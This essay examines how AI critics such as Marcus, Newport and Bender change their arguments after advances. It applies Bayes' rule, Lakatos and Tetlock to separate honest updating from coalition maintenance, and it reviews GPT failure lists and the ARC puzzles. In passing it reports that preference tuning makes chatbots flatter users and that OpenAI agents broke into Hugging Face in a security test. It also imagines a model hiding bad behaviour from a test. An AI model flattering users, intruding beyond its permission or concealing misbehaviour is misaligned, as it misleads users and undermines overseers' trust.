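# How Critics of AI Change Their Arguments After Each Advance

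## The critics, their arguments and the advances they responded to

After most capability demonstrations since 2019, some critics of artificial intelligence (AI) changed their arguments. A capability demonstration is a release, result or test that publicly showed what an AI system could or could not do. In 2019 the best-known language models, which produce text one word at a time, were terrible at arithmetic. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

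Repositioning means any such change, whatever its cause. Sometimes a critic is updating, which means changing a belief in proportion to how strongly new evidence bears on it. At other times the critic is engaged in coalition maintenance, which means changing arguments to preserve a conclusion, an identity or an alliance. The two can look the same from outside. Someone who stops saying that models cannot reason and starts saying that they waste electricity may have learned something about reasoning, or may have needed a new reason to oppose the companies.

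### Three camps

Capability skeptics argue that current AI systems can do less, or will improve less, than their makers say. The best known is Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. In *Math is hard* (October 2023), he wrote that language models "don't truly understand multiplication" however much data they train on. His evidence was a model that still got some answers wrong after researchers trained it on 50 million arithmetic records. He wrote that seventy percent would be a fine score for free throws, but that multiplication gives no partial credit. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, focuses more on the technology's future. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he argued that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability,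 and that nobody knows whether such a machine is possible.

Ethics critics object mainly to present harms, such as bias, labor exploitation and concentrated corporate power. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once worked at Google and now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), co-wrote the 2021 paper that nicknamed language models "stochastic parrots". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the term "AI" to a 1955 grant proposal and says it was marketing from the start. She counts the exploitation of data workers among the harms of trying to turn all human experience into data. Gebru also criticizes people who fear the technology. When Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, asked her how the public had come to expect godlike machines, she said billionaires' extinction warnings were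 a coded message that AI will bring utopia if they control it and apocalypse if anyone else does.

Safety advocates worry mainly about catastrophe from powerful AI, including loss of human control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states his conclusion in the title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, considers catastrophe a serious possibility but not a near certainty. Some people at AI companies share the worry. *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (Newport, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment science at Anthropic, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent.

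### "Fake" or "dangerous"

In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton divided critics more simply, into two camps, in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. External critics, who post on social networks and in newsletters, hold that AI "is fake and sucks", while internal critics, who build or study the systems, hold that it "is real and dangerous". Newton sided with the internal critics. He reconstructed the external critics' argument as saying that language models only predict and do not understand, so they cannot become superintelligent, that making them bigger brings shrinking gains, and that the flaw is permanent, so the investment will never pay off. He associated this view with Marcus, but conceded that Marcus did not quite say that AI was fake. He complained that such critics focused on AI's failures while engineers were extending what it could do.

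Marcus replied almost at once in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as flexible as a human mind, to arrive eventually, but not soon and not from bigger language models alone. He also thought current models were already dangerous, partly because they are unreliable. He argued that a system that cannot tell what is true can still produce propaganda, and one that makes things up can still be used to pick targets for a weapon. He listed fifteen other critics whom Newton had not mentioned, including Bender. The technology writer Edward Ongweso Jr. was harsher in *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots* (2024), calling Newton's scheme "at best useless" because sorting people by whether they think AI is real ignores who pays for it, what it costs and whom it harms.

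Benjamin Riley, an educator who counts himself a skeptic, sorted named AI skeptics into eight groups in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (Riley, 2024), with Marcus in a place of his own. For each group, he asked whether its members believed that AI was fake or that it sucked. His answer was no for seven groups, including the one around Gebru and Bender, who in his account see the technology's power as significant and dangerous. For the eighth, which includes the journalist Ed Zitron, his answer was "kind of". Riley had pressed Newton for examples other than Marcus, and Newton had offered only Zitron and the blog Pivot to AI. Newton's "fake" label therefore fitted some skeptics, but he had applied it to a field that mostly believed something else.

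David Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, took Marcus's side but conceded a fair point of Newton's that his opponents were slow to grant. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Karpf admitted that skeptics could look like people who said that AI could do text but not images, then images but not video, without ever acknowledging how fast AI was improving. He thought the companies had also made a string of failed predictions, and that critics should hold them to the stricter standard because they had more power.

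### Four claims

Each of Newton's two labels combines a claim about how capable AI is with a claim about how dangerous it is, as if one followed from the other. Karpf's counterexample is ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire and directs police to it. Its error rate stayed too high to rely on, but police departments bought it anyway, and its failures led them to waste millions and harass innocent people.

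Public debate mixes four kinds of claims that need different evidence. Claims about what AI systems can do now need tests, while claims about how fast they will improve need trends and forecasts. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) doubts the speed and scale of change that believers in imminent superintelligence predict, but thinks they are right about its direction. Claims about how dangerous the systems are depend on incidents, uses and arguments about control. Claims about what should be done depend on all of this and on values.

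A critic can change position on one claim and keep the others. Three years after his essay on multiplication, Marcus called the new proof "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), but denied in the same essay that AGI had arrived. Newport, by contrast, began to advocate intervention against the leading AI companies in September 2026, and by the end of the month he had made that demand the headline of *It’s Time to Investigate the AI Labs* (2026).

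| Claim | Marcus, 2023 to 2026 | Newport, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What systems can do now | Moved: from botched multiplication to an "amazing" proof | Agents built on language models are a common tool for programmers |
| How fast they will improve | AGI will come, but not soon | Superintelligence is many inventions away, if it is possible |
| How dangerous they are | Harmful already, partly because unreliable | "Cyber mayhem", not extinction |
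| What should be done | A dedicated regulator and a global treaty | Moved: outsiders must intervene |

Marcus's position changed less than it appears. In 2023 he was writing about a model working alone, while the 2026 proof came from a model that a gifted mathematician guided for months, with a separate program, Lean, checking the logic. The two opinions are therefore consistent. His views on regulation date from December 2024, and he does not revise them in the Riemann essay.

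Newport says he finally took this step because Anthropic employees were saying in public that their work might kill billions of people, which persuaded him that the companies were "far too weird" to act reasonably. His decision had little to do with any advance in AI. He supports outside restraint on the leading developers, as safety advocates do, but rejects their main reason for wanting it.

Critics who agree on a remedy are not always allies. In August, Bender (2026) urged readers to leave the "middle ground" for firm resistance to AI. In November, *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, 2026), from the podcast she hosts with the sociologist Alex Hanna, attacked leading Democrats for courting "AI safety" "grifters".

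### Chess and the definition of intelligence

The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Chess is the standard example. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second, but it could only play chess. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how people then stopped treating chess as a measure of thought. Hofstadter later argued that people keep redefining "real intelligence" so that it still sets humans apart.

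Vanity may explain part of this, but people also learned in 1997 that a machine could play chess superbly by brute search. Dropping a test for that reason is updating, whereas moving the goalposts means replacing a stated test with a harder one after a machine passes the first, without admitting that the machine passed. Marcus has at times admitted it. In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, he conceded that he had been wrong about Winograd schemas, puzzles in which common sense settles what a pronoun refers to, because machines beat them sooner than he had imagined.

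He returned to Deep Blue in his essay on the 2026 Riemann proof, comparing the proof to the 1997 match as brute force that would not generalize. Part of the comparison holds. The proof relied on specialized tools, namely Lean and a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, and contract law has nothing similar. But the model itself was not specialized. Claude also writes software and drafts letters, while Deep Blue could only play chess.

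The opposite complaint is that companies have lowered the standard for AGI. The term, which the physicist Mark Gubrud introduced in 1997, came to mean a system that could understand, learn and act across many domains as flexibly as a person. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves out understanding and counts only work that someone would pay for. The definition matters financially because, under an agreement of October 2025, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology last until OpenAI says that it has reached AGI. A panel of experts must now verify any such announcement. This is a sensible precaution against a company judging its own claim, but it does not settle what the experts should look for.

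In August 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the world was already in "the Singularity", a term that usually means the point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow. Bender and Hanna looked for the motives behind such claims in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026). Bender argues that "AI" has never named one coherent thing, so there is no goalpost to move. That protects her from the AI effect, but it also means that no result could ever count against her on the question of intelligence, and her factual claims have to be about something narrower.

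### How developers train a language model

Many of these disputes depend on what a language model is, which in turn depends on how developers make one. They first train it to predict the next word. A training program feeds the model an enormous amount of text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to reduce a penalty equal to −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave the word that actually followed. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.6, the penalty is about 0.51; at 0.9 it falls to about 0.11. Over trillions of predictions, the model learns grammar, facts and much else that helps it predict text.

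After this process, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers tune it on human preferences. People choose the better of two answers, and developers train a second model to predict these choices. They then adjust the language model toward answers that the second model scores highly. This makes a chatbot helpful and polite, but it can also lead it to flatter users, since people often prefer to hear that they are right.

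The next stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem with a known answer, or at software that must pass a set of tests. An automatic checker marks each attempt, and the training program makes the choices that led to success more likely. Nobody needs to have written a successful solution beforehand. The model still produces one word after another, but training now rewards it for getting the task right, whether or not the result resembles anything a person wrote. Bender describes these systems as models of how words are distributed in text that repeatedly output likely next words. This description fits next-word prediction well, but it fits reinforcement learning much less well.

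The same history makes it hard to judge whether Marcus was right. He told Newton in 2024 that if generative AI kept improving, the cause would probably be "other things beyond more data and compute". Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is arguably one of those things, and it helps most in fields where checking is easy, such as mathematics and programming. He therefore has a case on the narrow question of whether size alone would be enough. But he also wrote that month that progress had by many measures slowed, and for software this was wrong. The research organization METR measures the length of tasks that leading systems complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. Williams cites its finding that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024.

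### The cases, by date

- From 2019: Marcus publishes lists of tasks that GPT models fail, the researcher François Chollet sets the ARC puzzles, and later models catch up.
- November 2022 and March 2023: OpenAI releases ChatGPT and then GPT-4, and safety advocates and ethics critics fall out.
- August 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-5, to widespread disappointment.
- 2025 and 2026: coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, strain the phrase "just predicting the next word".
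- Spring 2026: Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview from general release as too dangerous.
- July 2026: OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test.
- September to November 2026: AI systems prove long-open mathematical problems, the Riemann hypothesis among them.

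## How to tell updating from coalition maintenance

Readers can often find out what a critic expected before a release, even though they cannot see the critic's motives. They can then use probability theory to work out how much the outcome should have changed the critic's belief.

### A worked example

Suppose a critic is 80% sure of a hypothesis, H: "these systems only match patterns". Before a new model comes out, she says that it has a 5% chance of succeeding at some task X if H is true, and a 60% chance if H is false. Write S for success. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the belief she should hold once the model has succeeded:

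P(H | S) = P(S | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(S | H) × P(H) + P(S | not H) × P(not H)]

The upright bar means "given". The part before the division sign is the chance that H is true and the model succeeds anyway, which is 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. The part in brackets adds the chance that H is false and the model succeeds, 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12, for a total of 0.16. Dividing 0.04 by 0.16 gives 25%, so the critic's odds should move from four to one in favor of H to three to one against it. If the model had failed, the formula would have given 0.76 ÷ 0.84, or about 90%.

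Now suppose that after the success she says X was never a serious test, and that a mere pattern matcher had a 50% chance of passing it. If 50% replaces the 5%, her belief falls only to about 77%. Both calculations are correct and differ only in that estimate, so the way to judge her revision is to check what she wrote before the release. A 50% chance also means that failure at X would have been weak support for H, raising her belief only to 83%. A critic who spent years citing failures at X as proof of H therefore cannot call X easy once a model passes unless she also withdraws the earlier argument.

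She may still have a good reason for the new number. Glover, in *Belief Systems*, considers a patient whose medicine does not work. The patient can think less of the doctor, suspect the pharmacist of filling the prescription wrongly, or give up on Western medicine. Some of these responses are more reasonable than others, but the patient cannot choose between them by logic alone. The critic can similarly doubt H, decide that X never required understanding, or suspect that the answers to X had leaked into the model's training data. A leak would justify the 50%, but she would need evidence for it other than the success she wants to explain.

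### Why disappointing releases count too

H can be true alongside a success or alongside a failure, F. Adding the two chances together gives:

P(H) = P(H | S) × P(S) + P(H | F) × P(F)

The critic's belief before the release is therefore a weighted average of the two beliefs she might hold afterwards. An average lies between the numbers being averaged, so if success would lower her belief, failure must raise it. In the example, 16% of 25 plus 84% of 90.5 gives the original 80.

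Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). His example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. A wicked life counted as proof of guilt, but so did a good one, because witches pretend to be virtuous. Both fear and calm in prison also counted as proof. Anyone who followed a single trial heard only half of this reasoning, and that half could sound sensible. Yudkowsky writes that this is why scientists record their predictions before they run an experiment.

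Every camp in the AI debate can fall into Spee's pattern. A capability skeptic can treat a failure as proof that the model does not understand, and a success as proof that it memorized the answer. A safety advocate can read bad behavior as proof of danger, and good behavior as proof that the model is hiding something. These arguments usually appear months apart, in response to different news, so a reader has to put them side by side to notice the pattern.

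Success would lower the critic's belief in H by 55 points, while failure would raise it by only about 10, because she thought failure more than five times as likely. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel out exactly. In this sense a failure is as informative as a success, and anyone who revises only after successes ignores half the evidence. How much a particular failure should change someone's belief depends on what they expected beforehand. An optimist who gave H only a 20% chance, but agreed with the critic about how hard X was, should rise to about 37% after a failure, a bigger shift than the critic's.

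Lopsided reactions can therefore be consistent. For example, a safety advocate might think a model is 50% likely to be dangerous, and expect a test to catch misbehavior 10% of the time if the model is dangerous and 1% of the time if it is safe. Misbehavior should then raise her belief that the model is dangerous to 91%, while a clean result should lower it to 48%. Given these numbers, it is reasonable for her to be very alarmed by misbehavior and barely reassured by a clean result, but not to become more alarmed by a clean result.

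### Why people resist the evidence

Few critics publish probabilities, and even scientists do not drop a theory at the first bad result. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought they were right not to. His radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973) described large theories as research programs, each with a "hard core" of claims its supporters refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of lesser assumptions they adjust when something goes wrong. If a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian keeps the law of gravitation and looks for errors in the assumptions about refraction, or proposes an unknown planet.

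Lakatos called a program progressive if its adjustments led it to predict surprising facts. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to calculate that a comet would return in seventy-two years, and it did. In a degenerating program, people devise theories only to fit what they already know. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose followers predicted that the working class would grow poorer and, when its living standards rose, explained the rise with a theory of imperialism. But he said that "it is not dishonest to stick to a degenerating programme" and try to rescue it, as long as its supporters keep the record of failures public.

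Marcus's arguments fit this description fairly well. His hard core is the claim that bigger language models alone will not produce AGI, and his lists of tasks that defeat them belong to the protective belt. Losing an item such as Winograd schemas does not refute the core, and he kept the record public when he conceded that one. It is harder to say whether his program is progressive. His 2024 remark to Newton about where further gains would come from preceded the gains of the next two years, so it deserves more credit than an explanation made up afterwards. But he did not name the methods, and such a loose forecast is hard to get wrong, unlike Halley's, which gave a date and a place in the sky.

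The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected the excuses people make when such forecasts fail. For almost twenty years he asked experts on politics and economics to rate the likelihood of three possible outcomes of future events, then compared their ratings with what happened. As Jason Collins recounts in a review of the resulting book, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, the experts who had missed had several defenses:

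- They had been almost right, and the outcome was a near miss.
- They were off on timing, and events would bear them out over a longer period.
- They had made "the right mistake", because it was better to be safe than sorry.
- Forecasting was hopeless anyway, an opinion that confident forecasters tended to discover only after seeing their scores.

Any of these excuses can be true. Tetlock tried adjusting the scores in the experts' favor for near misses and prudent errors, but the worst performers still did badly. He also noticed that almost nobody who claimed a near miss made the same allowance for rivals whose predictions had failed. This gives a simple test for excuses in the AI debate. A skeptic who says the AI bubble will burst later than expected and a safety advocate who says dangerous AI will arrive later than expected are both using the timing defense, so each should accept it from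 the other.

Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and "foxes", who draw on many small and sometimes conflicting ideas. When an outcome surprised them, foxes moved about 59% as far as Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs about 19%. The critic above should drop from 80% to 25%, but at these average rates a fox would drop only to about 48% and a hedgehog to about 70%. Moving too little is therefore ordinary among experts and poor evidence of bad faith. Part of the cause may be that, by Collins's account, few experts considered how likely an event would be if their own view of the world were wrong. Bayes' rule can't be applied without that estimate, which is the 60% in the example.

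The political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework to explain how policy changes over many years, and it includes an account of which beliefs people give up first. A coalition, in their definition quoted in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Advocacy Coalitions*, includes officials, interest-group leaders and researchers who share basic values and assumptions and "show a nontrivial degree of coordinated activity". Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) describe its members' beliefs as a hierarchy that also filters the information they take in. A deep core of basic values is at the top, followed by a policy core of beliefs about the issue in dispute and then by narrow secondary beliefs. The political scientist Paul Cairney, quoted in the glossary entry *deep core beliefs*, compares a change in the deep core to a "religious conversion".

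For an ethics critic, distrust of concentrated wealth might belong to the deep core, opposition to the big AI companies to the policy core, and an opinion about what chatbots can do to the secondary beliefs. Under the framework, the critic would revise the opinion about chatbots first after a striking demonstration. Jenkins-Smith and Sabatier, in *Evaluating the Advocacy Coalition Framework* (1994), reviewed six case studies, on subjects from Canadian education to American water policy, and found that they generally supported the framework but suggested revisions. None of the studies concerned a technology that improves every few months. Newport departed from the predicted order in September 2026, when he changed his mind about policy but kept his view of the technology.

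The framework also does not separate learning from face-saving. The entry *policy learning* quotes its founders as defining learning as a "relatively enduring alteration in thought or behavioral intention". A camp that quietly dropped a failed test and permanently adopted a safer one could meet that definition. The framework fits Bender and Hanna, who campaign together, better than it fits Marcus, who belongs to no obvious group. For someone like him, coalition maintenance would mean protecting a reputation or readership more than an alliance.

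Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, studied why belonging to a group affects judgments of fact. For *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (2013), he gave 1,750 American adults a short test of whether they stop to think before answering. He then told some of them that people who accept climate change score higher, told others that people who doubt it score higher, and asked whether the test was a good measure of open-mindedness. Opinions divided along political lines, most sharply among the people who had scored highest on the test. Conservatives were no more prone to this than liberals.

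Kahan argues that this behavior serves people well. One person's mistake about the climate has no effect on the climate, but that person can lose friends and standing by voicing an unwelcome opinion. People who reason well are also better at finding arguments for what their group already thinks. His subjects were ordinary members of the public, whose opinions on policy have little effect on anyone else. A prominent AI critic has more influence, and so more reason to be right, but also has more to lose by disappointing allies. At the least, Kahan's result is a reason not to take a critic's intelligence or credentials as a sign that the critic is updating.

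### Five checks

These theories suggest five questions to ask about any change of argument, whichever camp it comes from:

1. Did the person state a test beforehand?
2. Did the person concede the miss?
3. Does the person move in both directions?
4. Does the conclusion survive every change of premise?
5. Did the move cost the person allies or audience?

A useful test specifies a task, a standard for passing and preferably a date. Without such a test, the critic can choose between the 5% and the 50% after the fact. But the lack of a test proves little by itself. Lakatos suspected that Newtonian physicists would have been baffled if asked what would make them give up Newton. Bender's position that "AI" doesn't refer to anything coherent rules out a test of machine intelligence, so this check can apply only to her narrower claims, such as those about what the systems do with text.

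A concession has to come from the critic who made the mistake. Marcus's admission about Winograd schemas counts, but Karpf committed himself to much less when he said that skeptics in general had been slow to acknowledge progress. Only the original text can settle what a critic predicted, because memory is a poor guide. Many of Tetlock's experts recalled giving higher odds to what happened than they really had, and someone who honestly remembers being right sees nothing to concede.

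The check on direction applies most easily to timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level, such as matching humans at most work. Someone who shortens a timeline after an impressive release should lengthen it, at least a little, after a poor one. But the revisions need not balance over time. *What's BLUF?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that as data accumulate, a good estimate of a fixed quantity should move fairly steadily from the first guess toward the true value. If AI is improving faster than most people expected, honest forecasters will mostly shorten their timelines. Moving a forecast the wrong way, or treating a success and a failure as support for the same view, is a stronger sign of coalition maintenance.

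A conclusion that survives the failure of every reason given for it recalls Spee's witches, but people can also have several good reasons for one conclusion. Suppose a critic has three independent reasons for regulating AI companies, each with a 50% chance of being sound, and any one of them would be enough. The chance that at least one is sound is 87.5%. If events refute one reason, the chance falls to 75%, and if they refute two, it falls to 50%. The critic can reasonably go on supporting regulation, but with less confidence each time. It is suspicious when a critic replaces every reason that fails and stays exactly as sure as before. In Karpf's example of ShotSpotter, police bought a system that worked badly, and it did harm anyway. Critics can therefore consistently want oversight of such purchases whether or not the product works, but they should not present each new failure, or each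 new success, as further proof that they were right.

The hardest thing to measure is what a critic loses by changing position. People rarely annoy their allies for no reason, so a concession that does is more likely to be sincere. Bender's call in August 2026 for readers to abandon the "middle ground" shows how an ethics critic who praised a new model might lose friends. But a public conversion can also attract a new and larger audience, and a change that pleases everyone may still be honest. Evidence of a loss can therefore strengthen the case that a critic is updating, but its absence doesn't show that the critic is maintaining a coalition.

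### Innocent explanations

The charge of moving the goalposts usually comes from an opponent, and Weible and Nohrstedt note that coalition members are prone to the "devil shift", a tendency to see rivals as more powerful and malicious than they are. Several harmless processes can also look like bad faith.

The simplest explanation for an apparent change in critics' arguments is that different people were speaking. Imagine ten critics, each with one fixed test, ranging from writing a passable poem to proving a major theorem. As models pass the easier tests, the critics who set them concede or go quiet, while those with harder tests keep talking. To an outsider, the skeptics' standard seems to rise every year, although no individual has changed theirs. Karpf's picture of skeptics retreating from one medium to the next could therefore describe the group even if no one in it has retreated. Finding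 out whether individuals changed their standards requires following named people over time, so repeated surveys of the same experts are more useful than a collection of quotations.

Journalists and audiences also favor critics who don't change their minds. Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* notes that pundits fill cable news programs even though their forecasts are often badly wrong, and gives the example of the many who expected Hillary Clinton to win comfortably in 2016. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock agreed that people largely forget hedgehogs' wrong predictions, and noted that such experts typically belong to political or theoretical movements. A critic whose confidence drops from 80% to 25% after a new model comes out is less quotable, and a producer looking for a skeptic will call someone else. Critics then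 seem to the public never to learn, partly because those who did are no longer on the air. Critics with their own newsletters or podcasts don't need a producer, but their subscribers came for a particular opinion.

Critics sometimes change their arguments because the important question has changed. When chatbots could barely hold a conversation, it made sense to argue about whether they worked. Once employers and police forces rely on them, it makes sense to ask who is responsible for the damage they cause. The critic's older writing is again the best evidence. If the new concern was already there, as Marcus's worries about propaganda and weapons were in 2024, the critic didn't invent it to replace the old argument. If it appeared only in the week that the old argument failed, and the critic never mentioned the old argument again, coalition maintenance is more likely.

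## Tests the critics set: failure lists for GPT models and the ARC puzzles

Two critics made their judgments of language models unusually easy to check by publishing tests that other people could run on later models. Marcus published simple questions that the models got wrong. The AI researcher François Chollet created a set of puzzles based on his own definition of intelligence. Later models answered most of Marcus's questions correctly and solved nearly all of Chollet's puzzles, and both men then set harder tests.

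### Trophies, cookies and grape juice

In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020, Marcus treated OpenAI's GPT-2 as a test of an old philosophical dispute. Nativists, including Marcus, hold that a mind needs inborn structure, such as a grammar or a basic grasp of objects. Empiricists, in the tradition of John Locke, hold that experience is almost enough. OpenAI gave GPT-2 hardly any built-in knowledge and trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from eight million websites. If it could reason, the empiricists would have a strong case.

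Marcus praised GPT-2's fluency, then gave it the beginnings of sentences to complete. For two trophies on a table plus another, it gave the total as "five trophies". For four plates with one cookie on each, it gave the total number of cookies as "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". It completed a sentence about a person who grew up in Mykonos with "fluent Creole" as the language the person spoke. GPT-2 scored about 20.6% on a small benchmark of Marcus's own. He concluded that the empiricist experiment had so far failed and that it was time "to consider investing in different approaches".

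OpenAI released the much larger GPT-3 later that year. Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, responded in August with *GPT-3, Bloviator*. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague ran their questions. In one, a thirsty person with a cold pours a glass of cranberry juice, absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice, sniffs it, smells nothing and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 proposed sawing the door in half.

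The article printed failures and referred readers to Marcus and Davis, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, for the full results. They ran 157 tests on about 80 questions, trying most questions at two settings, one of which always returned the answer that the model rated most probable. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

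A printed list of failures doesn't show that rate. At GPT-3's rate, a critic has to run about 13 tests to collect six failures. If a later model failed one test in a hundred, the critic would need about 600. The two lists would look equally bad, although the second model would fail about one forty-fifth as often. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, from 2022, Davis openly described his examples as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and mentioned leaving out about ten correct answers to one story.

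### What happened when newer models took the tests

*Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put the GPT-2 questions to GPT-3 as part of an imaginary conversation with the physicist Stephen Hawking. Asked about two plates with a cookie on each, the model answered, "Two, of course." The setting probably helped, because a model trained only to continue text may continue a bare sentence as a joke or a story, whereas a conversation with a famous physicist makes a correct answer more likely. Some of the failures Marcus listed may therefore have occurred because the prompt did not make clear that it was a test.

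In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander ran a fuller retest on an improved version of GPT-3 and reported the results in *My Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten. The model now gave the right totals of three trophies and four cookies. It correctly answered between five and seven of nine questions that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly he marked it. He gave it four and a half out of six on questions that the original GPT-3 had failed. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, another LessWrong post, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, reported that the new model solved 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed.

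Alexander described a cycle in which a company releases an impressive model, and someone, "usually Gary Marcus", shows that it fails at trivial tasks and argues that these tasks need true intelligence. A bigger model then does them, and the objectors find slightly harder ones. In February 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made much the same charge in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*. He started from the GPT-2 list and the call for different approaches, and complained in the title that Marcus had fallen behind the models he was criticizing.

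Marcus had answered the general charge in 2022, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* quotes him conceding that "for any given example, the probability of a correct answer has gone up". But he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. He thought the examples were symptoms of a system that is unreliable because it lacks a model of the world, and that fixing them would leave that problem in place. Alexander partly agreed, pointing out that someone could address the complaints about ELIZA one by one without making it intelligent. ELIZA was a 1966 chatbot that matched keywords.

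Marcus also argues that published examples get into the training data. A commenter on *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* repeated his advice never to test a model on the exact wording of well-known questions. When GPT-4 appeared, Marcus complained that OpenAI had disclosed so little about its training that nobody outside could explain its successes or predict its failures. The complaint is fair, but leaked examples can't account for most of the improvement. Alexander had tried a similar new question alongside each of Marcus's and saw no sign of memorization. A reply to the commenter reported that GPT-4 did just as well on a couple of reworded examples. The web articles likely to be in the training data also mostly print the wrong answers.

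The argument about unreliability is stronger, and Marcus was already making it in 2020, when he complained in an essay that GPT-2's answers "vary wildly, in one trial to the next". But in the same essay he called the failures a "dealbreaker" that ruled out both understanding and reasoning, and the retests count against that larger claim. Unreliability is also a matter of degree, and Marcus never specified an error rate that would satisfy him, although his own 20.6% benchmark result would have been a good starting point.

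The psychologist Steven Pinker rejected the test in advance. He doubted that larger models would stop making such blunders, but wrote in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters* that even if they did, this would not show that they were approaching AGI. He therefore can't be accused of changing his standard after the models improved. But if he is right that success on these questions is not evidence about AGI, then critics can't use the models' failures as evidence either.

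### Chollet's definition and his puzzles

Chollet began with a definition. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a programmer can buy skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how well a system turns what it already knows and a little experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. Leaving out some technical weights, his formula has this form:

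intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalizing ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

The average covers the tasks on which the system reaches a required level of skill. The top of the fraction is larger when a task is less like anything the system has encountered, and the bottom is larger when the system needed more help. If one program learns a new game in ten rounds and another needs ten million to play it equally well, the first is more intelligent by this measure.

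The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) turns this into a test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small colored grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle from the public training set, the first grid of each pair has green lines on a black background. In the second, every black area the lines enclose has turned yellow. Most people see the rule in seconds. The hidden puzzles use other rules, so memorizing this one doesn't help much.

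According to Chollet, the best GPT scores on the ARC puzzles rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% when OpenAI used 172 times as much computing, at roughly $4,500 a puzzle. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC puzzles, but not on the ones in the test.

In a statement that the programmer Willison (2024) reproduced, Chollet called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase" and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". But he did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He proposed another standard, under which AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

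### Two harder versions

ARC-AGI-2 followed in early 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules or give symbols a meaning. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered that year's contest and that the best scored 24%. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions, so players have to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The score depends partly on how many actions a player takes compared with human testers, which brings the test closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence.

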